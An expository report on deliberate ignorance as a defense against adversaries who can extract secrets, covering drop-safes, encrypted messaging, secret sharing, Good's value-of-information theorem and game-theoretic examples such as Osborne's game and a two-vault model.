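# Deliberate ignorance as a defense against an adversary that can extract any secret

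## What it means to defend oneself by not knowing

Deliberate ignorance is the choice not to acquire, or no longer to hold, information that one could have. One reason to choose it is defense, since a person who does not hold a secret cannot give it up to a thief, a court or an interrogator. Shops that stay open late are an everyday example. Under Washington State's *Safety—Crime Prevention* (1989), a short robbery statute, most shops that sell to the public between eleven at night and six in the morning must have a drop-safe or another safe with limited access. Cash goes in through a slot, and the clerk cannot get it out. The shop must also post a notice in the window or door. Under the state's later rules, *Late Night Retail Worker Crime Prevention* (2002), the notice states that there is a safe in the store, that "Employees have no access to the safe", and that the register contains only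 enough cash to do business.

A clerk who has never known the combination can't reveal it, and a robber who reads the notice learns that threats will not open the safe. If the owner had instead given the clerk the combination and trained them to keep it secret, the safe's security would depend on how a frightened person behaves at gunpoint.

The question is when not holding information protects better than guarding it. Locks, loyalty and encryption make a secret harder to get, so they protect less as the adversary gets stronger. Against an adversary that can read any mind, file or machine, guarding gives no protection, and any remaining protection has to come from not holding the information.

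### Secrecy, lies and bad news

In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel gave deliberate ignorance its usual definition: the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. They sorted cases by the function the ignorance serves. People choose ignorance to avoid distress or regret, keep a surprise intact, perform better, stay impartial (an orchestra auditions players behind a screen), cope with too much information, or gain an advantage over someone else. Extraction means obtaining information by any means from someone or something that holds it, and defending against it is a case of seeking advantage. The definition of deliberate ignorance also covers declining to use knowledge one already has, as when a juror disregards improper evidence. This does not protect against extraction, because an interrogator can still get the evidence out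 of the juror.

Secrecy means holding information and keeping others from getting it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how government officials give information a designation such as "Secret" and then restrict access through physical security and need-to-know rules. Need-to-know is a border case between secrecy and ignorance. The agency still holds the secret, but an employee who doesn't need to know it does not, so an enemy who captures that employee cannot extract it.

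A deceiver also has to know the truth. A clerk who knows the combination and denies it is lying, and the lie fails against anyone who can read the clerk's mind. A clerk who really does not know it has nothing to hide from a mind reader. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related point about threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose examples include trucks with a sign much like the shop's. A person may deter a threat by pretending to be unable to understand it, but genuine ignorance may work better because the other side may find it more convincing. Credible ignorance, meaning ignorance that the adversary believes in, is easier to achieve against a strong adversary than a weak one, because a mind reader can confirm that the clerk does not know the combination, while an ordinary robber cannot tell an ignorant clerk from a stubborn one.

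The largest body of research on not wanting to know is about people who avoid information because it hurts. *Information Avoidance*, a review of this research by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, participants could learn whether they carried either of two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most of them thought more serious. No opponent was trying to get the result out of them. This suggests a rough test for telling the two motives apart, which is whether the person would still refuse to know if there were no adversary. An investor who won't look at a falling portfolio would still refuse, but a shop owner who avoids learning the combination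 to the safe because of robbers would probably agree to learn it.

### Four methods

A defender can choose not to learn a secret. The messaging service Signal has built its business around this. It encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and it never collects much of the data that other services log about who contacts whom. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight legal demands that the company has published since 2016, the latest on November 3, 2026. An earlier one, which Signal (2026) published in March, came from a grand jury that wanted information on 37 phone numbers. Seven of the accounts did not exist, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on 24, and it supplied data on six. These figures are limited evidence of how little Signal collects, since an account can be missing from a given period for ordinary reasons. The narrow request is better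 evidence. The grand jury asked only when each account was created and when it last connected, apparently because investigators had learned that Signal had little else to provide.

Splitting a secret keeps it in existence but leaves each person ignorant of the whole. Suppose a safe has a six-digit combination, and the manager knows the first three digits and the clerk knows the last three. Neither can open the safe alone, but a robber who gets the clerk's half has cut the possibilities from a million to a thousand. Secret sharing prevents this by splitting the secret mathematically, so that a set number of shares rebuilds it and fewer reveal nothing. Organizations use a similar but less strict method, compartmentalization, in which each member gets only the information their task requires.

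Erasing applies to information that the defender needed for a while. A clinic, for example, shreds old files. A messaging program deletes the key to each conversation when the conversation ends, so that someone who later seizes the phone cannot decrypt earlier messages. Cryptographers call this protection forward secrecy.

What a trained AI model has learned is spread over billions of numerical parameters, so nobody can simply look up a given fact and delete it. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds particular knowledge, while data filtering removes the material before training so that the model never learns it. Both matter most for open-weight models, because anyone, including an adversary, can download the parameters, inspect and retrain them, and query the model without limit.

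These defenses depend on timing. Erasure removes only the defender's copy, and others may survive in a backup, on a recipient's phone or in a photograph a burglar took last week. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted messages today and read them later if the key turns up. Deleting the key prevents this only if nobody has already taken it and nobody can compute it. Splitting a secret also involves a period of exposure, since somebody usually holds the whole secret before dividing it. Only a defender who never learned the secret avoids such a period.

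### What the adversary can do

The phrase "an adversary that can extract any secret" covers separate abilities, though it sounds like a single ability to find out anything. A defense against one of these abilities may do nothing against another.

An adversary can extract a secret only from a person or machine that holds it. This is true of torture, a subpoena, a stolen laptop and a perfect mind-reading device. If a clerk never knew the combination to a safe, no mind reader could get it from the clerk.

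Rediscovery means obtaining the same information without the holder, by inference, experiment or search. The robber can ignore the clerk and try combinations. Trying a million of them at ten seconds each would take 116 days of nonstop work, but a machine that can test them electronically could finish much sooner. Rediscovery takes the skills of a scientist or a codebreaker, and the clerk's ignorance does not slow it down.

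Prediction is the ability to forecast a decision by modeling the person who will make it. A robber who has watched a safe's owner for a month may know when the owner will come to empty it, even though the owner has not yet decided. Extraction makes prediction easier because a mind reader can see the owner's habits and plans. But if the owner will decide by tossing a coin tomorrow, the owner's mind contains no answer to extract today.

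An adversary that can extract any secret therefore does not necessarily have the other abilities. An adversary advanced enough to read minds may well be good at science too, but that is a further assumption that needs its own argument.

The founding theory of cryptography assumed almost the opposite opponent. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy who has unlimited time and manpower and knows which system the sender uses. This enemy cannot take the key, which Shannon assumes reaches the receiver by a channel safe from interception. In his account, the key is the only thing the legitimate reader knows and the enemy does not, so an enemy who could extract it from its holder could immediately read messages in even the strongest cipher.

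### Arbitrary and derivable secrets

How much ignorance helps depends on the kind of secret. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of Quist's work, reproduces testimony in which the physicist Louis Ridenour explained the difference to a US Senate committee in February 1946. If Ridenour thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody else can discover it. If he knows the critical mass of uranium-235 for a bomb and keeps that to himself, he is only telling his listener that "you must find it out for yourself, without my help", and competent physicists with the right materials will find it.

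The number is an arbitrary secret, which means that somebody chose it and could have chosen differently, as with a random key, a hiding place or the date of an invasion. Critical mass is a derivable secret, one that follows from nature or mathematics. According to *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, an arbitrary secret usually fits into a few words, so it is easy to steal, but its owner can change it after a theft. Scientific knowledge tends to fill long reports that only specialists understand, and no one can change it.

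Engineering falls between the two. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, told a House committee in 1945 that there were probably several ways to do things such as purifying the metals, and that his people had found one. He said other nations could do the same given the money, labor and organization, and that it was "merely a case of relative speed".

A defender who gives up an arbitrary secret, such as a random key, can make it unavailable to everyone, but also loses it permanently. Giving up a derivable secret only forces the adversary to work it out independently, and the defender can recover it the same way. A physicist who burns the notes on critical mass, for example, can redo the measurements.

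The chapter goes too far, however, in stating that an adversary cannot independently discover an arbitrary secret. An adversary can infer an invasion date from the movement of troop trains. A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, so an adversary can try them all within three hours on a lock that accepts one guess a second. The number of alternatives and the effort of checking each one protect an arbitrary secret. A random key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to go through them. Shannon recognized that a cipher's secrecy comes from the keys the sender might have chosen.

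Shannon also showed that a cipher can withstand unlimited search. Suppose the message is a single digit, and the sender adds a random secret digit as the key and keeps only the last digit of the sum. If the adversary intercepts a 7, the message may be 0 with key 7, 1 with key 6, and so on through all ten digits. Each key was equally likely, so the odds of each message are the same as before the interception. Shannon called this perfect secrecy and proved that it needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. This kind of protection is called information-theoretic security, and it holds however much computing power or mathematical skill the adversary has.

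Most encryption on the internet relies instead on computations that are too hard to carry out. Diffie and Hellman, in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), proposed that two strangers could agree on a key over a line open to eavesdroppers, as long as computing the key from the overheard messages was infeasible. In a toy version, one party secretly picks the exponent 6, raises 5 to that power, and announces the remainder after division by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and announces 19. Each then raises the other's number to their own secret exponent and takes the remainder again, and both get 2 as the shared key. An eavesdropper who hears 8 and 19 can find the exponents by trying all 22 possibilities. With numbers hundreds of digits long, that search is hopeless. But although each exponent began as an arbitrary choice, it can in principle be derived from the announced numbers, so its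 safety depends on nobody finding a faster method.

People and machines do find shortcuts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". No one had leaked them, and no one had to know of them already for the companies to find them. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. When a secret can be derived, such restrictions can only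 delay others from finding it. The companies are using that time to move their own systems, by the first half of 2027, to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and commitment

Whether ignorance is worthwhile depends on how the adversary responds to it, which game theory can describe. In the shop example, with invented numbers, the safe holds $5,000 and the register $50. A clerk who has the combination gives it up to a robber 80 percent of the time. The robber counts the risk of arrest as a $1,000 loss, and letting the clerk open the safe saves the owner $20 a night in trouble. An expected payoff is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The robber's expected payoff from robbing a clerk who has the combination is 0.8 × $5,000 + $50 − $1,000, or $3,050.

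| | Robber tries | Robber stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk has the combination | Owner −$4,030, robber +$3,050 | Owner +$20, robber $0 |
| Clerk does not have it | Owner −$50, robber −$950 | Owner $0, robber $0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If the owner can decide in private each night whether to share the combination, no cell of the table is an equilibrium. When robbers stay away, the owner is tempted to share the combination. Robbery then becomes profitable, and once it is likely, the owner stops sharing. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, with the owner sharing the combination on about 24 percent of nights and the robber striking on one night in 200.

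Commitment removes the temptation. It means giving up one's own freedom to choose in a way the other side can see. Looking back in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling summed up the idea by saying that power over an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". A safe that the clerk cannot open is such a commitment if robbers believe the notice, and their best choice is then to stay away every night. Compared with the random equilibrium, the owner gains only 25 cents a night, but the clerk is spared nearly two armed robberies a year.

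In a zero-sum game, such as a bet between two people, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two payoffs in every cell of the table add up to zero. Whether a game is zero-sum greatly affects whether knowing less can help. Robbery is not zero-sum, because a robber who doesn't notice the sign, or doesn't believe it, ends up in the lower left cell of the table, where the owner and the robber both lose.

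## When a lone decision-maker should refuse free information

The clerk in the late-night shop is safer without the combination because robbers respond to what the clerk knows. Someone betting on a horse has no such opponent. The value of information is the gain or loss in expected payoff from learning something before acting. The standard result in decision theory, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, is that free information never has negative value for a person who maximizes expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

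A lone decision-maker therefore needs a special reason to refuse free information, and every such reason involves giving up one of Good's premises.

### Good's theorem

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, and the bettor may decline to bet. The horses seem evenly matched, so each bet has an expected payoff of −$0.50 and the bettor declines. But an accurate weather forecast is available for free. Rain and sun are equally likely, and A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, while B has a 3/4 chance in the sun.

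| Expected payoff | Rain | Sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | +$0.25 | −$1.25 | −$0.50 |
| Bet on B | −$1.25 | +$0.25 | −$0.50 |
| No bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the forecast, the bettor has to choose one row and expects its average payoff, which is $0 at best. The forecast lets the bettor choose the best cell in each column and expect $0.25 either way, so it is worth 25 cents.

The general proof has the same form. Let p(E) be the probability of learning evidence E, U(a|E) the expected payoff of act a given E, and a* the best act for someone who does not look.

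1. The expected payoff of a* is its average over everything the person might have learned, or Σ p(E) U(a*|E).
2. Someone who has looked can still choose a*, so the best act after looking is at least as good for every E: max U(a|E) ≥ U(a*|E).
3. Averaging both sides gives Σ p(E) max U(a|E) ≥ Σ p(E) U(a*|E).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing at once. Looking is strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the evidence is. The theorem is about averages, so a person can still be unlucky. A bettor who follows the forecast loses $2 a quarter of the time.

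These three lines rely on several assumptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists some of them: acts must not affect the probabilities of states, the person's choices must stay consistent over time, and the probabilities must meet certain technical conditions. Looking must also leave the payoffs unchanged.

### Unusual payoffs and probabilities

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), described a taxi driver who threatens to spoil the play a passenger is going to see. The passenger could sensibly pay the driver to keep quiet. This does not contradict Good, because knowing the ending makes the evening worth less, so the information is not free. The people who gave up $10 to avoid a herpes result may have had a similar reason.

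A harder case arises when a person uses a set of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) describes two urns of ten marbles each, which together hold ten black and ten white marbles in an unknown split. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. However the marbles are divided, the overall chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

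Now suppose the bettor can learn which urn the coin selected. That urn might contain any mix of black and white marbles, or only one color, so the chance of black could now be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected payoff could be anything from −1 to 3. A bettor who always picks the option with the best worst case would then turn the bet down and get nothing. Before learning which urn it was, the same bettor would take the bet and expect to gain 1, so they would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid being told.

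Bradley and Steele think that good decision rules for such cases may permit a person to avoid free evidence but should never require it. Another remedy is commitment. If the bettor places the bet before hearing about the urn, the news cannot harm them. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the value of information for this cautious type of person cannot be negative if they can adopt a policy of ignoring it, but it can be negative if they have to act on what they learn.

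Whether to refuse free information can also depend on the rules of probability. Standard probability theory assumes countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some theorists require this only for finite lists, which allows a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability zero, although one of them must win.

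Suppose a machine flips a fair coin to decide how to pick a number. On heads, it picks 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. On tails, it runs the strange lottery. Every number has a positive probability under heads and zero probability under tails, so anyone who sees the number becomes certain of heads. They will then take a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Before looking, they expect that bet to lose 50 cents on average, so they should refuse to look. The first step of the proof fails here because the averages over the evidence no longer match the original probabilities. The example needs infinitely many possible numbers, so it has little bearing on practical secrets.

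### Blurred evidence and dislike of risk

Good also assumed that an observation gives an exact answer to some question. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, argue that the theorem is less obvious than it seems, partly because real observations can be blurred. Their example is a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three adjacent ones, so if the hand is at 53, the viewer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

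Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position, and the other pays the same if it is at an even one. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so a sensible person buys neither. If the hand is at 53, however, a glance leaves two even positions and one odd one possible. The bet on even now seems worth 67 cents, so the person buys it and loses. The same thing happens at every position. Since the person knows this in advance, they should not look.

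Ahmed and Salow hold that the glance does not tell the person exactly which three positions it has left open. If it did, someone who saw that the hand was between 52 and 54 could work out that it was at 53, and a blurred glance would reveal the exact position. The main objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, and some philosophers have worked out alternative treatments of the clock that are consistent with Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle this dispute. They argue only that "look before you leap" can't be a platitude if it depends on the outcome.

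The example also works only if the glance leaves the person more than 25 percent confident of each neighboring position. If they are instead 80 percent confident of the middle position and 10 percent confident of each neighbor, they buy the winning bet and looking helps. The example is therefore a real exception on one account of perception, but it doesn't justify distrusting blurred evidence in general.

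The other counterexample drops the assumption that the decision-maker maximizes expected payoff. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. In the first problem, one option pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, and the other pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. In the second problem, both options also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100, so the second option always pays $1 million. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first problem and the certain $1 million in the second.

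Suppose they can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it is, their choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both problems become a choice between $1 million for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Anyone who makes that choice the same way both times will, in one of the problems, drop the option they now prefer, so in that problem they have a reason not to learn. Critics reply that such preferences are irrational, since a bookmaker could charge them a fee for withholding information. Ahmed and Salow leave that question open.

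A weaker principle proposed in place of Good's is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free. This does not require learning the answer. For example, a bettor could program a computer to choose a bet according to what a coin is made of, and never find out the material. This is useful to a defender because a machine can act on a fact that no person knows, but an adversary who can read machines could still extract it.

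### Doubting one's own reasoning

A person may also expect to misuse what they learn. Good's proof assumes that the person is certain they will update by conditionalization, meaning that after learning E, they will give a claim the same probability they previously gave it on the supposition that E is true. Neth points out that even a person who always updates this way may have grounds to doubt that they will do so next time.

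In Neth's first case, Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 or losing $2, or decline to bet. The first flip tells her nothing about the second. But she thinks that, with probability ε, seeing one result would convince her that the other is due and lead her to bet. The bet has an expected payoff of −$0.50, so looking at the first flip has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars.

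In the second case the coin has an unknown bias, so the first flip is useful. After seeing heads, Ann should give heads a 2/3 chance on the next flip and take a bet that wins or loses $1, which is worth 33 cents. If she becomes overconfident, she will instead take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 by her present probabilities. (Neth has the overconfident Ann 90 percent sure of heads, but the two bets would then look equally good to her, so she must be slightly more confident for the example to work.) If ε is the chance that she becomes overconfident, the value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is more than one in seven.

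Neth proves that if lapses are unrelated to which act is best, any chance of a lapse makes it right to refuse information for some set of choices. But that set may be contrived, and a small risk of error often leaves useful information worth having, as Ann's second case illustrates. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) has a related result for people who do update incorrectly. They cannot count on a clear signal being worth more to them than a noisier version of it, unless their method of updating is essentially the standard one.

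Neth applies the argument to manipulation. Even if a manipulative person tells only the truth, a listener may be better off not hearing it. The argument holds only if listeners doubt their own reasoning, because a listener who was certain to allow correctly for the speaker's motives would lose nothing by listening.

A manipulator can also make lapses more costly than they are in Neth's model. Suppose Ann believes that a manipulator knows how the second flip will land and will make her overconfident only when her bet would lose. Each lapse then turns a $1 loss into a $10 loss, and she should refuse to look if the chance of a lapse is more than 1 in 27.

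Good noted in 1974 that his theorem does not cover cases where one person decides whether another should learn something before choosing. An employer who doubts an employee's judgment may therefore have reason to withhold free information, even if the employee wants it.

### Paying to avoid bad news

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what the act causes. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the evidential theory sometimes recommends paying for ignorance that does no good.

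In one example, John's captors have flipped a coin in private and will torture him if it landed tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with 90 percent probability if the coin landed tails, and green with 90 percent probability if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, regardless of how the coin landed. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

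If John does not pay, a red light means a 90 percent chance of torture. If he pays, the red light he sees may be rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture and he can be somewhat more hopeful. Under evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay. But the coin has already landed and no later choice depends on the light, so paying would only make the bad news less reliable.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their calculation depends on a disputed view of how to reason after memory loss, and that on one rival view paying would not make John any more hopeful. Ahmed had argued in 2021 that a theory deserves comparison with an ostrich only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fine. The evidential theory does not recommend this. In any case, the example is a poor model for defense, because John's ignorance does not protect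 him from anything.

Isaacs and Levinstein also describe a person who pays $1 not to learn what a predictor has put in a box, to keep their later self from choosing differently. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) objects more generally that people who follow evidential decision theory can foresee regretting their decisions.

### When looking changes the odds

John's payment could not change the coin, but looking sometimes does change what the decision depends on. In an example of Seidenfeld's, looking lowers the probability of the good state from 0.75 to 0.60. Suppose a courier earns $100 for getting a package through and loses a $20 deposit if a robber takes it. The road is clear with probability 0.75. A courier who goes without looking expects 0.75 × $100 − 0.25 × $20, or $70.

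The courier could instead send a scout, who always reports correctly whether a robber is waiting. But robbers notice the scout and realize a package is coming, so the chance of a clear road falls to 0.60. The courier now goes only when the road is clear and expects 0.60 × $100, or $60. If the odds had stayed the same, the scout's report would have been worth $5, because the courier would avoid losing the deposit. The change in the odds costs $15, so the courier should refuse the report even though it is free and accurate.

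This is called act-state dependence, because a person's act affects the probabilities of the states that determine the payoff. Good's proof assumes the odds are the same whether or not the person looks. Once the scout has gone out, however, the courier can no longer get the original $70 by ignoring the report, because the expected payoff of going regardless is now only 0.60 × $100 − 0.40 × $20, or $52.

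For a lone decision-maker, an adversary's behavior is part of the state of the world, so an adversary who reacts to the decision-maker's learning makes that state depend on the learning. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* makes a similar point about information that a person acquires publicly, which can change that person's own starting probabilities and therefore the information's value. If the courier could look without the robbers noticing or expecting it, Good's theorem would apply again. This is impossible against a mind reader, who can see what the defender has learned and act on it.

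The courier should refuse the scout only if sending one lowers the chance of a clear road below 0.70, where the harm from the robbers' reaction outweighs the value of the report. If the chance fell only to 0.72, the courier would expect $72 and should send the scout, even though the robbers react. This calculation takes the robbers' reaction as given. In reality, they decide whether to wait on the road based on what they expect the courier to do, so finding the right probability requires a model of both sides.

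## When knowing less gives a better result against an opponent

Free and accurate information can lower a player's equilibrium payoff when each side acts on what it expects the other to do, as the courier and the robbers do. The loss comes from how the opponent reacts.

### Osborne's game

The usual example comes from a textbook by the game theorist Martin Osborne. It also appears in SIPTA's summer-school slides, *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), and Wheeler works through it with the same payoffs in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. A row player chooses top or bottom while a column player chooses left, middle or right, and neither sees the other's choice. The world is in one of two equally likely states, which differ only in the column player's payoffs for middle and right. Some payoffs depend on a number ε between 0 and 1/2, set here at 0.4. The row player's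 payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, top | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.2 |
| State 1, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, top | 1, 0.8 | 1, 1.2 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If the row player chooses top, the column player gets 0.8 from left and an average of 0.6 from either middle or right. If the row player chooses bottom, the column player gets 2 from left and an average of 1.5 from either of the others. Left is therefore the column player's best choice either way. The row player can work this out and chooses bottom, getting 2 instead of the 1 that top would give. The column player also gets 2.

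Now suppose the column player learns the state, and the row player knows this but doesn't learn the state. In state 1, the column player gets more from right than from left, whether the row player chooses top (1.2 against 0.8) or bottom (3 against 2). In state 2, the same is true of middle. The row player can therefore rule out left. Against middle or right, the row player gets 1 from top and nothing from bottom, so the row player switches to top, and the column player gets 1.2.

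If the row player had kept choosing bottom, the information would have raised the column player's payoff from 2 to 3, as one would expect from Good's theorem. But the row player switches, which lowers the column player's payoff by 1.8. With a smaller ε, the switch reduces the payoff more. At ε = 0.1, for example, the informed column player gets only 0.3.

Promising to ignore the information doesn't help the column player. They can still choose left, but the row player has no reason to expect it, and left against top gives the column player only 0.8. The row player is also worse off, getting 1 instead of 2, so both would prefer the column player not to know.

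Wheeler compares this to the market for used cars. Suppose, with invented prices, that a good car is worth $8,000 to a dealer and $10,000 to a buyer, a bad one is worth $2,000 and $4,000, and half the cars are good. A buyer who can't tell which cars are good will pay at most $7,000, so a dealer who knows keeps the good cars and sells only the bad ones. If the buyer can see that the dealer doesn't know either, every car sells, because an average car is worth $5,000 to the dealer and $7,000 to the buyer. If each sale price is halfway between what the car is worth to the dealer and to the buyer, the dealer's average gain per car, counting unsold cars, doubles from $500 to $1,000.

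Seeing an opponent's move can also hurt. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) describes two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose production costs nothing and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units. If the two choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If the second can see the first's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units. The second's best response is to make 3, so the first earns $18 and the second earns $9. The second would like to keep making 4 units regardless, but the first knows that making 3 will be more profitable for the second once the 6 are on the market.

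Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, unless the allowed changes are restricted, almost any game can be changed slightly so that a player gets more information and a lower payoff. This does not imply that information usually does harm, because the proof is only about which changes are possible.

### Secret and open knowledge

When the column player learns the state in Osborne's game, the row player knows that the column player has learned it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual analysis is mistaken because it compares the equilibria of two different games. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game and proves that if one player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

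In a variation on Osborne's game, chance decides whether the column player learns the state, and the row player knows the odds but not the outcome. An uninformed column player chooses left, and an informed one chooses middle or right. The row player therefore does better by choosing bottom if the column player is probably uninformed, and top if the column player is probably informed.

| | Row player thinks column is probably uninformed | Row player thinks column is probably informed |
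|---|---|---|
| Column player knows the state | 3 | 1.2 |
| Column player does not know | 2 | 0.8 |

The column player does better by knowing the state, whatever the row player believes. The harm comes entirely from the row player's belief that the column player knows it. The column player therefore does worst when the row player holds this belief and is wrong.

Two of these four cells are impossible against an adversary who can read minds: secret knowledge, with a payoff of 3, and unjust suspicion, with a payoff of 0.8. The column player can then either know the state and get 1.2 or not know it and get 2. The ignorance is also credible, since the adversary can check it.

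A mind reader would also learn the state from an informed column player, but the column player would still get 1.2, as in the version in SIPTA's slides where both players learn the state. The result would be different if the column player had to make a binding choice in plain view before the row player moved. An informed column player could then choose left, the row player would respond with bottom, and both would get 2. Knowing the state therefore harms the column player in Osborne's game only if the opponent sees what the column player knows but does not see a binding choice.

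### Pure conflict and shared goals

In a zero-sum game, extra information never hurts the player who gets it, even if the opponent knows about it. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, explain that these games have only one equilibrium payoff, which extra information cannot lower for the player who gets it. This payoff is the most a player can guarantee on average, however the opponent plays. A player who learns something can still use the old strategy, which still guarantees the old payoff. The column player's payoff of 2 in Osborne's game was not guaranteed, because it depended on the row player having a reason to choose bottom. De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2010), in *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, extend the result to games where each player has some private information.

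However, using information can reveal it, which matters when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose a smuggler's goods will sell at only one of two markets, north or south. Each night the smuggler takes the road to one market, and a customs officer watches one of the two roads. The officer doesn't know which market will buy the goods, but finds out afterward which road the smuggler took. Nobody learns what sold until the end of the season.

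A smuggler who knows the right market and always goes there has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on the first night and almost none after that, since the officer then knows which road to watch. A smuggler who picks a road at random has a 25 percent chance each night. By a formula of Aumann and Maschler, which Lehrer and Rosenberg extend, an informed smuggler can't average more than a 25 percent success rate in the long run either. The knowledge is nearly worthless over a long season, but it does no harm because the smuggler can act as if ignorant.

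If the officer could read minds, the knowledge would harm the smuggler. The officer would watch the right road from the first night, and an informed smuggler would never succeed. An ignorant smuggler who tossed a coin on the way out each night would still succeed a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the zero-sum result, which concerns information that only one player receives, because here the officer receives it too.

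At the other extreme, some games have a single outcome that is best for everyone. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove that such an outcome is always an equilibrium, and that with less information the players cannot reach an equilibrium that any of them would prefer. For example, a better map can only help two rescuers looking for the same lost hiker. They also prove a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, some game with those payoffs has a player who does better when there is less information.

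Osborne's game falls between the two extremes. Both players would rather get 2 each than what they get when the column player knows the state, so their interests partly align. But the column player would get 3 by exploiting a row player who chose bottom, so the row player has to guard against that. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) found that in another group of games with mixed interests, the better informed of two players can earn less than the other in the only equilibrium. That player knows more about the economic facts but may be less sure what the rival will do.

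### Two vaults

When an adversary can extract whatever the defender knows, the defender has to weigh how useful a fact is against the harm if the adversary learns it. In an example invented for this report, a weapon is equally likely to be in either of two vaults, and the defender has one guard. The attacker can break into one vault, and if the guard is there, the attack is stopped with probability g. If the attacker gets the weapon, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 1.

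The defender can avoid knowing where the weapon is, for instance by having a machine shuffle it with a dummy in an identical crate. In that case, the guard tosses a coin to pick a vault after the attacker has chosen a target.

If only the defender knows the weapon's location, the guard goes to the right vault and the attacker has to guess. The attacker picks that vault half the time and then gets past the guard with probability 1 − g, so the expected loss is (1 − g)/2. If both know, the attacker and the guard both go to the right vault, and the expected loss is 1 − g. If neither knows, the attacker picks the right vault half the time and the guard is there in half of those cases, so the expected loss is 1/2 × (1 − g/2), or (2 − g)/4.

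| Who knows the location | Expected loss | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defender | (1 − g)/2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Both | 1 − g | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | (2 − g)/4 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| Only the attacker | 1 − g/2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The defender always does best by knowing the location and keeping it secret, as the zero-sum result predicts. If the adversary can extract the location, the defender must choose between the second and third rows, and ignorance is better only if g is less than 2/3. With a guard who stops half of all attacks, ignorance cuts the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.375. With a guard who stops 90 percent, it raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.275, because a defender who doesn't know the location may post the guard at the wrong vault.

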